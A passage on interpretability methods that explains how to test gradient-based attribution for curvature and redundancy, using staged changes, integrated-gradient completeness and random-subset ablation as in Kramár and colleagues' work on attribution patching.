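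Making the same change in stages shows whether curvature is the problem. If the approximation holds, a tenth of the change has a tenth of the effect. In the saturated attention head, moving *q* a tenth of the way from 3 to −3 lowers the output by 0.006, while the full move lowers it by 0.995. If integrated gradients fail completeness, the average needs more points or a different path.

To check for redundancy, a user can remove groups of components together, including groups with low scores, and compare each group's effect with the sum of its components' individual effects. Kramár and colleagues developed a systematic version of this check for attribution patching. It replaces many random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking. Comparing subsets with and without a given component gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the method missed.

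Their calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, but random subsets can still expose some redundancy. In the min(1, *a* + *b*) example, suppose each input has a 10% chance of being included in each subset. A subset containing *a* lowers the output when it also contains *b*, so the estimated effect of *a* is 0.1 instead of zero. Larger subsets make such pairs easier to find, but they also mix in more effects from other components.
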